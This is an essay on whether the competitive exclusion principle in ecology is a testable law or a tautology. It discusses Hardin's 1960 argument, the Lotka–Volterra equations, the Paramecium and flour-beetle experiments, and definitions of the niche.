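# Whether the competitive exclusion principle is a testable law or a tautology

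## What does the competitive exclusion principle say?

In ecology, the competitive exclusion principle is the claim that two species cannot live in the same way in the same place indefinitely, because one will eliminate the other. Ecologists have used it to explain why similar species that share a habitat tend to differ in what they eat or where they look for food, and why other very similar species occupy separate ranges. Schoener (1982), in *The Controversy over Interspecific Competition*, recalled that for about a quarter of a century the prevailing view was that competition is the dominant interaction between species, and he put the principle first among the propositions of that view.

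Ecologists and philosophers have long disagreed about what kind of claim the competitive exclusion principle is. Some consider it a law of nature that experiments have confirmed, and others consider it a piece of mathematics. Still others dismiss it as a tautology, a statement that is true by logic or by the meaning of its words.

### Hardin's four words

The best-known wording of the principle is "Complete competitors cannot coexist," from the American biologist Garrett Hardin's *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960). Hardin wrote that he chose these four words because each is ambiguous. He thought that nobody yet knew the principle's exact limits, and that openly unclear wording would remind readers that this work was unfinished.

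Each word in "complete competitors cannot coexist" is ambiguous. "Complete" leaves open how alike two species have to be. "Competitors" could be species that eat the same food, or species that poison or fight each other. "Coexist" doesn't specify a length of time or a size of area. Much of the later dispute is about "cannot", which could mean that coexistence is logically impossible, as when we say a bachelor cannot be married, or that it is impossible in fact, as when we say a pig cannot fly.

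Hardin also gave a longer version with three conditions. Suppose that:

1. two populations that do not interbreed occupy precisely the same niche,
2. they live in the same territory, and
3. population A multiplies even the least bit faster than population B.

Then A will eventually displace B, and B will die out. A niche here is roughly a species' way of life, meaning its place in the community, its food and its habits. Ecologists have defined the word in several ways, and whether the principle is testable depends partly on the definition used. Two populations that meet the first two conditions are called complete competitors.

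Hardin called this the weak form, because of the "if" in the third condition. It implies nothing about two populations that multiply at exactly the same rate. In practice, he wrote, people always use a stronger form without the "if": when two complete competitors are put together, one of them will disappear. To get from the weak form to the strong one, he relied on what he called the axiom of inequality, that no two things or processes in the real world are precisely equal. He granted that the axiom is often trivial, since one postage stamp is as good as another. But he thought it was never trivial for rates of multiplication, because even the smallest difference compounds. He presented the axiom as a very old and general idea and gave no measurements showing that it holds for any particular pair of species.

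Hardin's second wording of the principle was that ecological differentiation is the necessary condition for coexistence, so if two species live together indefinitely, their niches must differ somehow. The two wordings are logically equivalent, but ecologists use them differently. An ecologist can use the first to predict an extinction or, knowing that both species survive, use the second to infer a difference that may not have been observed yet.

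### Two depositors and an odd bank

To show how a tiny difference could be enough for one species to exclude another, Hardin imagined a bank with only two depositors. The bank pays one 2 percent compound interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined funds reach two million dollars, it confiscates one million, taking from each in proportion to their holdings. The two-million-dollar limit stands for the finite food and shelter of a habitat, and the interest rates stand for how efficiently the two species produce offspring.

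Give each depositor half a million dollars to begin with. Every period multiplies the ratio of the richer account to the poorer one by

$$\frac{1.0201}{1.02} \approx 1.000098,$$

a gain of about 0.0098 percent. The confiscations come roughly every 35 periods and leave the ratio as it was, since they take the same fraction from both accounts. After 1,000 periods the ratio is only about 1.10, and the money stands at 52 percent to 48. It takes some 7,000 periods for one account to become twice the other. For a million-fold gap the number of periods is

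$$\frac{\ln 1{,}000{,}000}{\ln 1.000098} \approx 141{,}000,$$

and by then the poorer depositor has a dollar or two left. Arithmetic of this kind never brings an account to exactly zero. Hardin therefore stipulated that nobody can divide a penny, and on that rule the poorer depositor loses his last one after about 190,000 periods. In nature the single animal or plant does the job of the penny.

The conclusion therefore follows from the set-up, however small the difference in interest. But if a period is a generation of one year, 141,000 periods are longer than the time since the last ice age began, and Hardin did say that he was thinking on the scale of geological time. The set-up also keeps the rates constant, whereas the axiom of inequality guarantees only that they differ at any given moment. The same depositor might not always have the better rate, and if the advantage passed back and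 forth evenly, neither account need ever run out.

### The Lotka–Volterra equations

The bank is a verbal stand-in for mathematics that Vito Volterra, an Italian mathematician, and Alfred Lotka, an American one, had worked out decades earlier. Their starting point is a single population that grows quickly while it is small and levels off as its habitat fills. For two species, each equation gets an extra term for the crowding that the rival causes. In the notation of LibreTexts' *Lotka-Volterra formulation*, slightly rearranged, the pair of equations is

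$$\frac{dN_1}{dt} = r_1 N_1\left(1-\frac{N_1+\alpha_{12}N_2}{K_1}\right)$$

$$\frac{dN_2}{dt} = r_2 N_2\left(1-\frac{N_2+\alpha_{21}N_1}{K_2}\right)$$

Here $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the population sizes of the two species, and $dN_1/dt$ and $dN_2/dt$ are their rates of change. $r_1$ is the growth rate per individual that species 1 would have in an empty habitat, and $K_1$ is its carrying capacity, the population size at which it levels off when it lives alone. $r_2$ and $K_2$ are the same quantities for species 2.

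The remaining symbols, $\alpha_{12}$ and $\alpha_{21}$, are the competition coefficients. $\alpha_{12}$ is the effect of one individual of species 2 on the growth of species 1, relative to the effect of one more individual of species 1. If $\alpha_{12}$ is 2, each member of species 2 slows the growth of species 1 as much as two more members of species 1 would. $\alpha_{21}$ measures the effect of species 1 on species 2, and the two coefficients need not be equal. The expression in large brackets is the share of room still left. It is close to 1 in an empty habitat, 0 in a full one, and negative in an overfull one, where the population shrinks.

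When will both species last? The standard way to find out is to make each of them rare in turn and see whether it can recover. Let species 2 live alone at its carrying capacity, so that $N_2 = K_2$, and add a handful of species 1. With $N_1$ close to zero, species 1 grows per individual at the rate

$$r_1\left(1-\frac{\alpha_{12}K_2}{K_1}\right),$$

which is positive if $K_1/K_2$ is greater than $\alpha_{12}$. Now swap the roles. A handful of species 2 among $K_1$ individuals of species 1 grows at the rate $r_2(1-\alpha_{21}K_1/K_2)$, which is positive if $K_1/K_2$ is less than $1/\alpha_{21}$. For stable coexistence both must hold at once:

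$$\alpha_{12} < \frac{K_1}{K_2} < \frac{1}{\alpha_{21}}.$$

If $K_1 = 100$ and $K_2 = 90$, the ratio in the middle is 1.11. If the species are complete competitors, an individual of one crowds the other as much as it crowds its own kind, so both coefficients are 1. The window then runs from 1 to 1, and no ratio can fall inside it. A few individuals of species 1 placed among 90 of species 2 will increase at 10 percent of their maximum rate, while a few of species 2 placed among 100 of species 1 will decline, so species 2 goes extinct.

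Lower both coefficients to 0.8, perhaps because the two species now take partly different food. The window opens to between 0.8 and 1.25, and 1.11 lies inside. Each species can now grow when it is rare, and the populations settle at about 78 and 28 individuals, which is a little more in total than either species could reach alone. Two further settings of the coefficients complete the set of possible outcomes:

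| $\alpha_{12}$ | $\alpha_{21}$ | Species 1 when rare | Species 2 when rare | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | grows | declines | species 1 alone |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | grows | grows | both persist |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | declines | grows | species 2 alone |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | declines | declines | depends on the starting numbers |

According to LibreTexts, these equations do not require each species to inhibit itself more than it inhibits the other for the two to coexist, although textbooks often say they do. It gives an example in which both species persist even though one inhibits itself with a strength of 1 and its rival with a strength of 1.153. The test that still works in such cases is whether each species can grow from low numbers.

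Differentiation is necessary for coexistence, but it is not always enough. With these carrying capacities, species 2 still dies out when the coefficients are both 0.9 or both 0.95, even though the two species are no longer complete competitors. The equations therefore predict exclusion in more cases than the principle, which covers only complete competition.

In that extreme case, Hardin's third condition, that one species multiplies faster, is not always enough for exclusion. Suppose both coefficients are 1 and both carrying capacities are 100. The bracket is then the same in both equations, so both populations stop growing when they add up to 100, whatever the mixture, even if $r_1$ is twice $r_2$. The species with the higher rate takes a bigger share of the empty habitat, but both species remain. Hardin's conclusion follows only if "multiplies faster" means faster in a crowded habitat,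 or if something keeps making room, as the confiscations do in the bank.

### From Grinnell to "Gause's principle"

The idea was in print before the equations existed. In *Chestnut-backed Chickadee* (1904), the American naturalist Joseph Grinnell argued that a small Californian bird was unlikely to spread much further because neighbouring areas already held related birds that were well adapted to the food there. Two species with approximately the same food habits, he wrote, were not likely to stay evenly balanced for long in one region: "One will crowd out the other". The survivor would be the species better fitted to local conditions, "though ever so slightly". This is very close to Hardin's weak form, except that Grinnell has "not likely" where Hardin has "cannot". Grinnell also allowed that a change in conditions, such as the arrival of new plants, could reverse the advantage.

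Volterra gave the argument its mathematical form in 1926. Hutchinson (1957) summarised the result in *Concluding Remarks* as showing that two species that use and are limited by a common resource cannot coexist in a limited system under constant conditions. Lotka extended the analysis in 1932.

Later experiments attached a different name to the idea, that of the Russian biologist G. F. Gause. *The Struggle for Existence* (1934) describes how he grew two species of *Paramecium*, single-celled animals that feed on bacteria, in small tubes with fresh food every day. In one series, *P. aurelia* alone levelled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* alone at 64. When grown together, both increased until about the fifth day, when they were taking all the food between them. *P. aurelia* then gradually displaced *P. caudatum*. Further cultures under these conditions always ended with one species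 entirely gone.

Gause's figures fall on the borderline of the coexistence condition. From the food that each species used, he estimated that one unit of *P. caudatum* counted as 1.64 units of *P. aurelia*, and one unit of *P. aurelia* as 0.61 units of *P. caudatum*. The ratio of the carrying capacities, 105 to 64, is also 1.64, and so is 1 divided by 0.61. They had to agree, because he calculated the coefficients from the same two carrying capacities. In this borderline case, the equations alone would let any mixture stay as it was. But Gause took out a tenth of each culture every day to count the animals and then destroyed the sample, much like a daily 10 percent confiscation in Hardin's bank. That made room, and *P. aurelia* filled more of it each time because its growth rate was higher, at 1.12 against 0.79. Gause himself wrote that the turnover of the population is a new factor in the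 second stage of the contest.

The result was not a fixed ranking of the two species. In later work with two colleagues, Gause found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster when the food did not include a bacterium whose waste held it back, while *P. aurelia* tolerated waste products better. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* shows that *P. caudatum* coexisted with a third species, *P. bursaria*, which fed mainly on yeast cells while the other two fed mainly on floating bacteria.

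The principle became a public controversy on 21 March 1944, when the British Ecological Society held a meeting on the ecology of closely related species. About sixty people attended the meeting, which was at Burlington House in London according to the catalogue entry for *Symposium on 'The Ecology of Closely Allied Species'* (1945). The ornithologist David Lack spoke in favour of what the report of the meeting called Gause's contention, as did Charles Elton, whose sense of "niche" Hardin later adopted. A Captain Diver objected that the mathematics and the experiments were dangerously oversimplified, that "similar ecology" was hard to define, and that many similar species of plants and animals apparently lived and fed together. Lack recalled in his autobiography, quoted by Schoener, that he "was widely disbelieved".

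Lack initially rejected the principle. He read Gause in 1939 and dismissed him, and he once thought that the different beaks of the Galápagos finches had no particular importance for their diet. He later changed his mind, and Hardin quotes his new reasoning from the book *Darwin's Finches*. Lack argued that two bird species with the same food and the same other needs should compete, and that one should eliminate the other because the chance that they are equally well adapted is negligible. Yet three species of ground finch live together on the same islands, so he concluded that something must keep them from competing effectively. His argument assumes the axiom of inequality when it treats the chance of equal adaptation as negligible, and it infers an unseen difference between the species from their survival.

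Lack did more than anyone to make "Gause's principle" the usual name, but Hardin thought the name was a mistake. In Hardin's view, Gause had not stated the principle clearly, had misunderstood its relation to theory by supposing that experiments could test it, and had openly credited others with the idea. Hardin also cited three ecologists, Gilbert, Reynoldson and Hobart, who held that Gause never stated anything like the principle named after him. That goes too far, since Gause did write that "both species survive indefinitely only when they occupy different niches in the microcosm", which is essentially Hardin's second wording of the principle.

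Hardin was right about priority, since Gause credited Volterra, Lotka and, before both, the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane in 1924. A descriptive name avoids the problem of crediting everyone. Otherwise, the idea would have been called the "Grinnell-Volterra-Lotka-Gause-Lack principle", and even that name could have become outdated if someone found an earlier source.

### Four meanings of "tautology"

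The course page *Community Ecology* quotes Sinclair and colleagues (2006) on whether the principle is "trivial and untestable". People who call the principle a tautology may have any of four complaints in mind, including these two, and a reply to one may not answer the other three.

The simplest form of the tautology objection is that the principle is true by definition. If an ecologist defines complete competitors as species so alike that one must eliminate the other, then "complete competitors cannot coexist" is true in the same way as "bachelors are unmarried", and observation cannot test it. The same problem arises if "having different niches" is defined as whatever allows species to coexist. To avoid it, an ecologist needs a way to describe niches without referring to which species survive. Whether Hardin's formula is true by definition depends on what "complete" means, which he deliberately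 left vague.

A second complaint, that the principle is **provable by mathematics**, is correct as far as it goes. If both competition coefficients are 1 and the carrying capacities differ, it follows by algebra that one species goes extinct, whatever anybody observes. But the proof only shows what happens if the equations hold. Pythagoras's theorem is also beyond refutation, yet a surveyor can find that a large triangle on the curved Earth does not obey it. Whether any two real species behave as the equations require has to be measured. The principle can therefore be provable and still have empirical content, as long as the theorem is not mistaken for a description of nature.

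A claim may also be **impossible to refute in practice** without being true by definition or provable. "Every species will one day die out" might well be false, but no observation could show that it is, because a species that is alive today may still die out tomorrow. The weak form is somewhat like this, since "ultimately" sets no deadline. After 1,000 periods, Hardin's two accounts would stand at 52 and 48 percent, and an observer would have no grounds for calling the prediction wrong. An ecologist who finds two similar species living together can ask for more time or keep looking for a difference between them. Hardin accepted this and held that facts, as people ordinarily understand them, could neither prove nor disprove the principle. The complaint is then about how ecologists use the claim. If they use the outcome to decide whether the two species were complete competitors, the test is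 circular.

Finally, the principle may be **empty because of unlisted exceptions**. Hardly anyone thinks it holds in all circumstances, so it carries a stated or implied qualification such as "other things being equal". Hutchinson believed that the principle was a real empirical generalisation of fundamental importance, but still described it as true except where there are good reasons not to expect it to be. He added a joke, credited to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, in which Newton's first law says that a body stays at rest or moves in a straight line "except when it doesn't". Writing the exceptions down before looking at the result avoids this problem. Lecture slides from the University of Northern British Columbia (UNBC) do this for the Lotka–Volterra equations by listing the conditions they assume: no migration, no time lags, no age or genetic structure, resources in limited supply,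 constant coefficients and carrying capacities, and crowding effects that increase linearly with numbers. Suppose two species met all of these conditions, and independent measurements put both competition coefficients at 1 and the carrying capacities at 100 and 90. Their stable coexistence would then count against the equations, unless the list ended with "and so on", because an unlisted exception could then explain the result.

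## Why did Hardin hold that no experiment could refute it?

Under the heading "The Question of Evidence", Hardin explained why experiments like Gause's could neither prove nor disprove the principle.

### Mixing two similar species

Hardin asked his readers to imagine that they believed the principle and set out to prove it. An ecologist in that position would:

1. find two species that do not interbreed and seem to have the same ecology,
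2. put them together in one place, and
3. wait.

If one species wipes out the other in an experiment, the ecologist says he has proved the principle. If both persist indefinitely, he still believes the principle, decides that the species must differ in some subtle way he missed, and goes back to look for the difference. Hardin quoted and agreed with Gilbert, Reynoldson and Hobart, who had remarked in 1952 that there is "a danger of a circular process here".

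The reasoning is circular because the ecologist uses the result of the experiment to decide whether the two species were complete competitors. He first assumes that they were. If one species goes extinct, he keeps that assumption, and if they coexist, he drops it, so no result can count against the principle. Extinction is also weak evidence for the principle, since the Lotka–Volterra equations predict exclusion for some incomplete competitors too.

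Under the axiom of inequality, any two species differ in something, so a search for a difference between them will always succeed. Real, Báez and colleagues (2022), in *Making the competitive exclusion principle operational at the biogeographical scale*, point out that Hardin applied the axiom only to his third condition, the rates of multiplication, although it would also rule out the first two. If no two species have exactly the same niche, there are no complete competitors, and the strong form of the principle applies to no species.

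An ecologist can avoid this by saying how large a difference must be before it can explain coexistence. In the earlier example, two species with carrying capacities of 100 and 90 and equal competition coefficients both persist only if the coefficients are below 0.9. If one species eats slightly more of a certain seed, that difference explains their coexistence only if it lowers the coefficients that far. Hardin set no such threshold, but he defended the ecologist's procedure with one argument he called empirical and another he called theoretical.

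### Park's flour beetles

Hardin called the empirical argument "essentially an acknowledgement of ignorance". When biologists bring together two similar species that have lived apart, they rarely know enough to predict which will exclude the other. He quoted Darwin, who suggested trying to imagine how to give one species an advantage over another and thought we would probably not know what to do in a single case.

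Hardin's evidence was the work of Thomas Park, an ecologist at the University of Chicago who had spent more than a decade on two species of flour beetle, *Tribolium confusum* and *T. castaneum*. *Park's Tribolium competition experiments* (Edmunds, Cushing and colleagues, 2003) recounts that Park deliberately chose close relatives, drawing on Darwin's remark that the struggle is generally more severe between species of the same genus. Park kept the beetles together in closed containers under various conditions. One species always died out, after 180 to 1,470 days, but not always the same one. Under some conditions, the winner varied even between cultures that Park had tried to treat identically.

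These results show how little anyone knew about the two beetles, but someone who believed the strong form could still have predicted an extinction in every culture without saying which species would die out. A single lasting mixture would have counted against that prediction. When two species persist, ignorance gives the ecologist a reason to suspect an overlooked difference between them. It gives him an equally good reason to doubt that they had the same niche when one of them dies out, but Hardin's ecologist raises the doubt only when the result goes against the principle.

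The second doubt proved justified for the beetles. According to Edmunds and colleagues, the two species affect each other mainly by eating each other's young. Larvae and adults eat eggs, and adults eat pupae. Researchers did not fully recognise this until 1970, and by then ecologists had long cited Park's results as evidence that two nearly identical species cannot live on a single limiting resource. But a species that eats its rival's eggs can eliminate the rival whether or not the two need the same food.

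Park himself thought that experiments could test the principle. In 1957 he warned that it "runs the risk of becoming dogma" and wrote that it would be exciting if careful work turned up exceptions. His last experiment, which he published with P. H. Leslie and D. B. Mertz in 1968, may have produced one. They started 25 mixed cultures with different numbers of each species, in vials holding 8 grams of medium at 29 °C. Every 30 days they counted the adults and moved all the beetles, including eggs and larvae, to fresh medium.

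In 24 of the cultures one species died out. The exception began with 4 adults of *T. castaneum* and 32 of *T. confusum*. By day 270 it had fewer than ten adult *T. castaneum*. The species died out in two other cultures on day 510, but in this one it stayed at 10 to 21 adults for nearly a year, while *T. confusum* slowly fell from 120 to 55. Then both species increased suddenly, twice, at about the same times. Both were still present when the experiment ended on day 960, after more than 30 generations.

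Leslie, Park and Mertz could not explain this satisfactorily. According to Edmunds and colleagues, they concluded, "seemingly reluctantly", that they had not observed coexistence. They responded much as Hardin's imaginary ecologist does, but they had reasonable grounds for caution. Some losing species in Park's cultures had lasted as long as 1,470 days, so survival to day 960 does not rule out a slow extinction.

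Edmunds and colleagues offered a different explanation, using a model that tracks larvae, pupae and adults separately and includes the eating of eggs and pupae. When the two species affect each other strongly enough, the starting numbers determine which of three lasting outcomes follows. Either *T. castaneum* survives alone, *T. confusum* survives alone, or both persist in numbers that alternate between high and low. They used realistic values for flour beetles but did not fit the model to the 1968 counts, which they considered inadequate for that. Lasting coexistence is therefore a serious possibility for that one culture, but the model does not establish that it happened.

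### The comparison with Newton's first law

Hardin's theoretical argument compares the competitive exclusion principle to Newton's first law, which states that a body stays at rest or moves in a straight line unless a force compels it to change. He imagined an observer in space who tries to verify this law by itself. Gravity acts everywhere, so the observer will never see a body move in an exactly straight line. If he did, he would say that it verified the law. When he sees a body follow a curve, he says that a force must have compelled it and counts this as verification too. Physicists accept Newton's first law although testing it in isolation would be circular, so Hardin saw no reason to treat the competitive exclusion principle differently.

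But physicists have ways of working out a force without looking at the motion they want to explain. Newton's comparison of the Moon with falling objects is an example. Near the Earth's surface, objects fall with an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at

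$$\frac{9.8}{60^2}\approx 0.0027 \text{ metres per second squared.}$$

The Moon's actual acceleration follows from the radius of its orbit, about 384 million metres, and the 2.36 million seconds it takes to go round:

$$\frac{4\pi^2\times 3.84\times 10^{8}}{(2.36\times 10^{6})^2}\approx 0.0027 \text{ metres per second squared.}$$

The two figures agree, but they could have differed, because the first is based on objects falling on Earth and does not depend on the curve of the Moon's path. If they had differed, saying that some force must be bending the path by just the right amount would not have reconciled them.

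Eliot, in *Competition Theory and Channeling Explanation*, quotes the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who says that physicists know when a force will act, since a massive object always attracts other masses, and that they have a rule for adding several forces together. She adds that many other subjects lack this kind of knowledge. To have it for niches, an ecologist would need to list the features of a way of life that matter for competition, measure them in species kept apart, and find a rule for calculating from those measurements how strongly the species will limit each other.

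Hardin named no such measurement or rule. He relied on Elton's sense of "niche", which emphasizes an animal's relations to food and enemies. Justus (2019), in *Ecological Theory and the Superfluous Niche*, shows why this does not settle whether two species have the same niche. Elton's niches could be as broad or as narrow as the ecologist liked. One belonged to small animals that suck sap, such as aphids, and another to all the carnivores that prey on small mammals. Many species can share a niche of this kind, and Elton never used the idea to explain competition. If two species of aphid persist on the same pine tree, Elton's definition allows one ecologist to call it a refutation of the principle and another to divide the sap-sucking niche in two.

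Justus makes a related complaint that Gause never explained how to get the competition coefficient from a description of two niches. Gause wrote that the coefficient approaches 1 for species in the same niche and is zero for species in different ones. In practice, though, he came nearer than Hardin to having an equivalent of force, because he took his coefficients from cultures in which each species lived alone. Those cultures served roughly the same purpose as falling objects did for Newton, at least for two species in a glass tube with one kind of food.

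### Testing a whole model

Hardin considered the competitive exclusion principle one element in a system of ecological thought, and therefore impossible to test by itself. He drew a general lesson from Newton's law: "We do not test isolated laws, one by one." Scientists test a whole conceptual model by comparing its predictions with data. When a prediction fails, they change the model, but no rule determines which part to change. Hardin thought aesthetic preference plays some part in the choice.

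Philosophers call this idea the Duhem–Quine thesis, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine, though Hardin cited neither of them. An ecologist who predicts an extinction relies on the principle but also assumes that the two species have the same niche, that neither has a refuge, that conditions stay constant, and that the experiment lasts long enough. If both species survive, the principle or at least one of these assumptions is false. The ecologist cannot tell which by logic alone, and so can always keep the principle by rejecting an assumption instead.

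Scientists could hold on to any claim despite a contrary experiment, including the claims they have abandoned, so this possibility gives the competitive exclusion principle no special protection. Hardin's own example was the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. He was right that physicists did not have to respond to the result in any particular way, but they still gave up the ether.

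The history of Newton's laws shows that the choice can be reasonable. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus strayed from its predicted path. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet should be. Observers found Neptune close to that position in 1846. Mercury strayed too, and Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, which astronomers named Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein accounted for Mercury's motion with a new theory of gravity.

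Like Hardin's ecologist, Le Verrier kept the law and assumed that he had missed something. This was respectable because his missing planet had to have a certain mass and position in the sky, so other people could check whether it was there. An ecologist who assumes a hidden niche difference can also make that assumption testable by saying what the difference is and how large it must be.

How far coexistence should shake someone's belief in the principle depends on how well he knew the two species beforehand. Suppose an ecologist is 90 percent confident in the strong form. Suppose also that two species have an even chance of coexisting, except that complete competitors never coexist if the strong form is true. He mixes two species and they coexist. If he had been only 50 percent sure that they were complete competitors, Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, lowers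 his confidence in the strong form to

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.5}{0.9\times 0.5+0.1}\approx 0.82.$$

If independent measurements had made him 99 percent sure, the 0.5 in this formula would become 0.01, and the same observation would lower his confidence in the principle to about 0.08 instead of lowering it only slightly.

Hardin's argument also contains a tension. He began by asserting that only theory can establish the truth of the principle. But if scientists test whole models against data, and the principle is part of such a model, then data can count against the model, and ecologists may decide to drop the principle. Testing whole models supports the modest claim that no experiment can refute the principle in isolation, but not the claim that facts have no bearing on it. Hardin also conceded that nobody yet knew what the whole ecological system was, and nobody can derive a prediction from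 a model until someone writes down its other parts.

Eliot reads Hardin as saying that the principle is a logical truth, and answers that being imprecise or hard to test does not make a claim a tautology. Eliot adds that ecologists, including Park, have repeatedly tested the principle. He infers that they use "niche" in a way that allows for the possibility of two species sharing one permanently.

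### The replies in *Science*

Hardin's article appeared in *Science* in April 1960, and the first reply came in August from LaMont Cole, an ecologist at Cornell University. Cole had been one of Park's first graduate students, according to Blomquist's *Population Regulation and the Life History Studies of LaMont Cole* (2007). In *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), Cole argued that there was little reason, and no need, to believe the principle as usually formulated. He also warned that such a "trite maxim" could lead people to neglect important evidence.

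The first of these objections applies only to the strong form, which depends on the unmeasured axiom of inequality. The weak form doesn't need that axiom. Cole's warning about neglected evidence concerns the habits of ecologists and would be fair even if both forms were true. A firm believer in the principle could easily set aside a result like the odd beetle culture of 1968.

Cole then had what Blomquist describes as an acrimonious exchange with the biologist Leigh Van Valen. Cole thought that competition was everywhere, and that a balance between competition within species and competition between them let rivals coexist for a long time. Such coexistence contradicts neither form of the principle, because two species are not complete competitors if members of each limit their own species more than they limit the other.

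Van Valen, objecting to Cole, thought that competition was rare because one competitor is quickly replaced. His argument assumes that exclusion occurs. If he was right, ecologists would seldom see exclusion in nature. They would mostly find species that already differ, which is also what they would find if those species had never competed. The axiom of inequality also doesn't guarantee that replacement will be quick, since the two accounts in Hardin's bank example drifted apart slowly.

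In *Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle*, Savile (1960) wrote that under severe conditions in the Arctic, the physical environment frequently overrides competition among plants. The plants then grow in an essentially random arrangement, and related species with extremely similar requirements often coexist. Harsh weather alone is not enough to produce this coexistence. If frost kills the same fraction of both species, it acts like the confiscations in Hardin's bank, and the species that multiplies faster still wins in the end. The slower species is safe only if the weather keeps changing which of the two is slower, or if chance has more influence than either species' growth rate. In both cases, Hardin's third condition does not hold in any lasting way. Savile's Arctic plants are therefore evidence against the strong form of the principle but not against the weak form.

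Savile also suggested that a mixed population may suffer so much less disease that the benefit offsets competition. This could happen if each disease attacks mainly one species and spreads best where that species is common. The equivalent in Hardin's bank would be an interest rate that falls as a depositor's share of the money grows. Suppose the bank lowers each depositor's rate by a tenth of a percentage point multiplied by his share. If the depositor who starts with a rate of 2.01 percent holds 55 percent of the money, he earns 2.01 minus 0.055, or 1.955 percent. The other starts with a rate of 2 percent and earns 2 minus 0.045, which is also 1.955 percent. The accounts settle at 55 to 45, and neither depositor goes broke.

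A defender of the principle can answer that two plants with different diseases have different niches, since Elton's definition of a niche includes an animal's enemies and extends naturally to plant diseases. The answer is fair if a botanist recorded which diseases attack each plant, and how badly, before anyone asked why the two grow together. If he looked for the diseases only because both plants had survived, he is doing what Gilbert, Reynoldson and Hobart warned about.

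## Can complete competitors be identified before one of them disappears?

To test the competitive exclusion principle fairly, an ecologist must identify two species as complete competitors before anyone knows whether both will survive. That requires first deciding what counts as the same niche. According to *A vacant niche*, Hutchinson complained in 1978 that people still used the word "niche" without a clear idea of what two closely related species could not share. In *A gentle depilation of the niche*, Hurlbert (1981) compared 26 definitions and comments from earlier writers. One writer likened the niche to baling wire and putty, because it holds ill-fitting pieces together and hides the gaps.

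### Grinnell's place, Elton's role and Hutchinson's space

Joseph Grinnell thought of a niche as a place. In 1917 he described the California thrasher, a bird of the dense scrub called chaparral. As Justus recounts, Grinnell noted that the bird's small wings suit the short flights that thick undergrowth allows, and that its drab plumage hides it from predators. On this view, two species have the same niche if they occupy the same smallest unit of habitat.

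An ecologist could check in advance whether two species share a habitat unit by marking off units according to vegetation and climate. But each unit would then contain many species, including birds and mice that hardly affect each other, and the principle would be false. Grinnell wrote in 1924 that the ultimate unit of habitat is occupied by "just one species or subspecies". If that is part of the definition, the principle cannot fail, because finding two species in one unit only shows that the unit must be divided further.

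Charles Elton thought of a niche as a role. He wrote in 1927 that an ecologist who says "there goes a badger" should be thinking of the animal's place in its community, as if he had said "there goes the vicar". Two species have the same niche in this sense if they have the same relations to food and enemies, which an ecologist can record before the species ever meet. Morrow (2024), in *Niches and Niche Models*, gives the example of the American robin and the Eurasian blackbird, which occupy similar positions in different ecosystems. An ecologist can compare their diets without knowing whether the two birds could live together. But Elton gave no rule for how similar two diets must be before one species excludes the other.

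Hutchinson defined the niche more exactly in 1957. He imagined a graph with one axis for every environmental variable that affects a species, such as temperature, salinity or the size of its food. A species' **fundamental niche** is the set of points on this graph at which it could persist indefinitely without competitors. Its **realized niche** is the part it occupies when competitors are present.

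Suppose one fish can live at 5 to 20 °C on prey 2 to 6 millimetres long, and another at 10 to 25 °C on prey 4 to 8 millimetres long. If we consider only temperature and prey size, each fundamental niche is a rectangle, and the two rectangles overlap between 10 and 20 °C and between 4 and 6 millimetres. A biologist can find both rectangles by rearing each species alone, so fundamental niches can in principle be known before the species compete.

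Hutchinson called the case of two identical fundamental niches "quasi-tautological" and too unlikely to be of empirical interest. He restated the principle to say that where two species' fundamental niches overlap, only one of the species survives, or in his terms, that realized niches do not intersect. He wrote that observation could verify or falsify this claim, and that if it proved false everywhere, resources in nature would presumably never be limiting.

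One of Hutchinson's examples was a pair of small freshwater crustaceans. *Gammarus pulex* can reproduce two or three times as fast as *G. duebeni*, but *G. duebeni* tolerates more salt. Biologists can measure both traits in animals kept apart, and the results suggest that *G. pulex* will take over in fresh water while *G. duebeni* survives in brackish water. In the British Isles, *G. pulex* was the common species in England, and *G. duebeni* lived in Ireland and on most of the Scottish islands. Collectors had found them together only on the Isle of Man, where *G. pulex* had probably arrived recently. He thought the case was nearly as clear as one could want, although nobody could explain why some waters suitable for *G. duebeni* contained neither species.

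Hurlbert found a problem with how Hutchinson represented food on his graphs. Each point has a single food size, but a real lake contains prey of many sizes at once. If the axis shows the average size instead, two fish can share a point on the graph and still eat different prey. Both might survive there, so their realized niches would intersect, but few ecologists would treat that as evidence against the principle.

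Justus objects that the realized niche cannot support the principle because the concept already assumes it. He quotes a 1978 passage in which Hutchinson derived realized niches by supposing that exclusion occurs wherever fundamental niches overlap. Hutchinson's 1957 definition is less vulnerable to this objection because it assigns each species whatever part of the overlap it survives in, which allows both to survive in the same part. But ecologists can find a realized niche only by observing where a species survives alongside its competitors, so the concept cannot help them identify complete competitors before one disappears.

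### An endless list of possible differences

An ecologist who finds no difference between two niches cannot conclude that none exists. Eliot quotes a 1990 textbook in which Begon and colleagues wrote that niche differentiation is often difficult to establish and that it is "impossible to prove the absence of it". If two species match in ten respects and both survive, they may still differ in an eleventh. Morrow thinks a niche has an enormous and perhaps indeterminate number of variables, of which most studies can examine only a few.

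A long search can also turn up differences that are not real. Suppose an ecologist tests 20 independent variables in which two species do not actually differ, and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm each time. The chance that he reports at least one difference is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

Hutchinson expected careful study of closely related species living together to always reveal ecological differences. His examples included about 18 species of cone snail in Hawaii and six species of tit. He also anticipated a sceptic's objection that two species whose differences are very hard to find are about as alike as real species get, so their coexistence should count against the principle.

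Hutchinson replied that an ecologist can sometimes show that a small difference matters. The bills of two of Lack's ground finches, *Geospiza fortis* and *G. fuliginosa*, differ in size on Galápagos islands where both species live, but are intermediate on islands where only one does. This pattern would be hard to explain if the small difference in food size did not matter to the birds. Hardin's imaginary ecologist had no evidence beyond the survival of both species, but the comparison between islands provides some.

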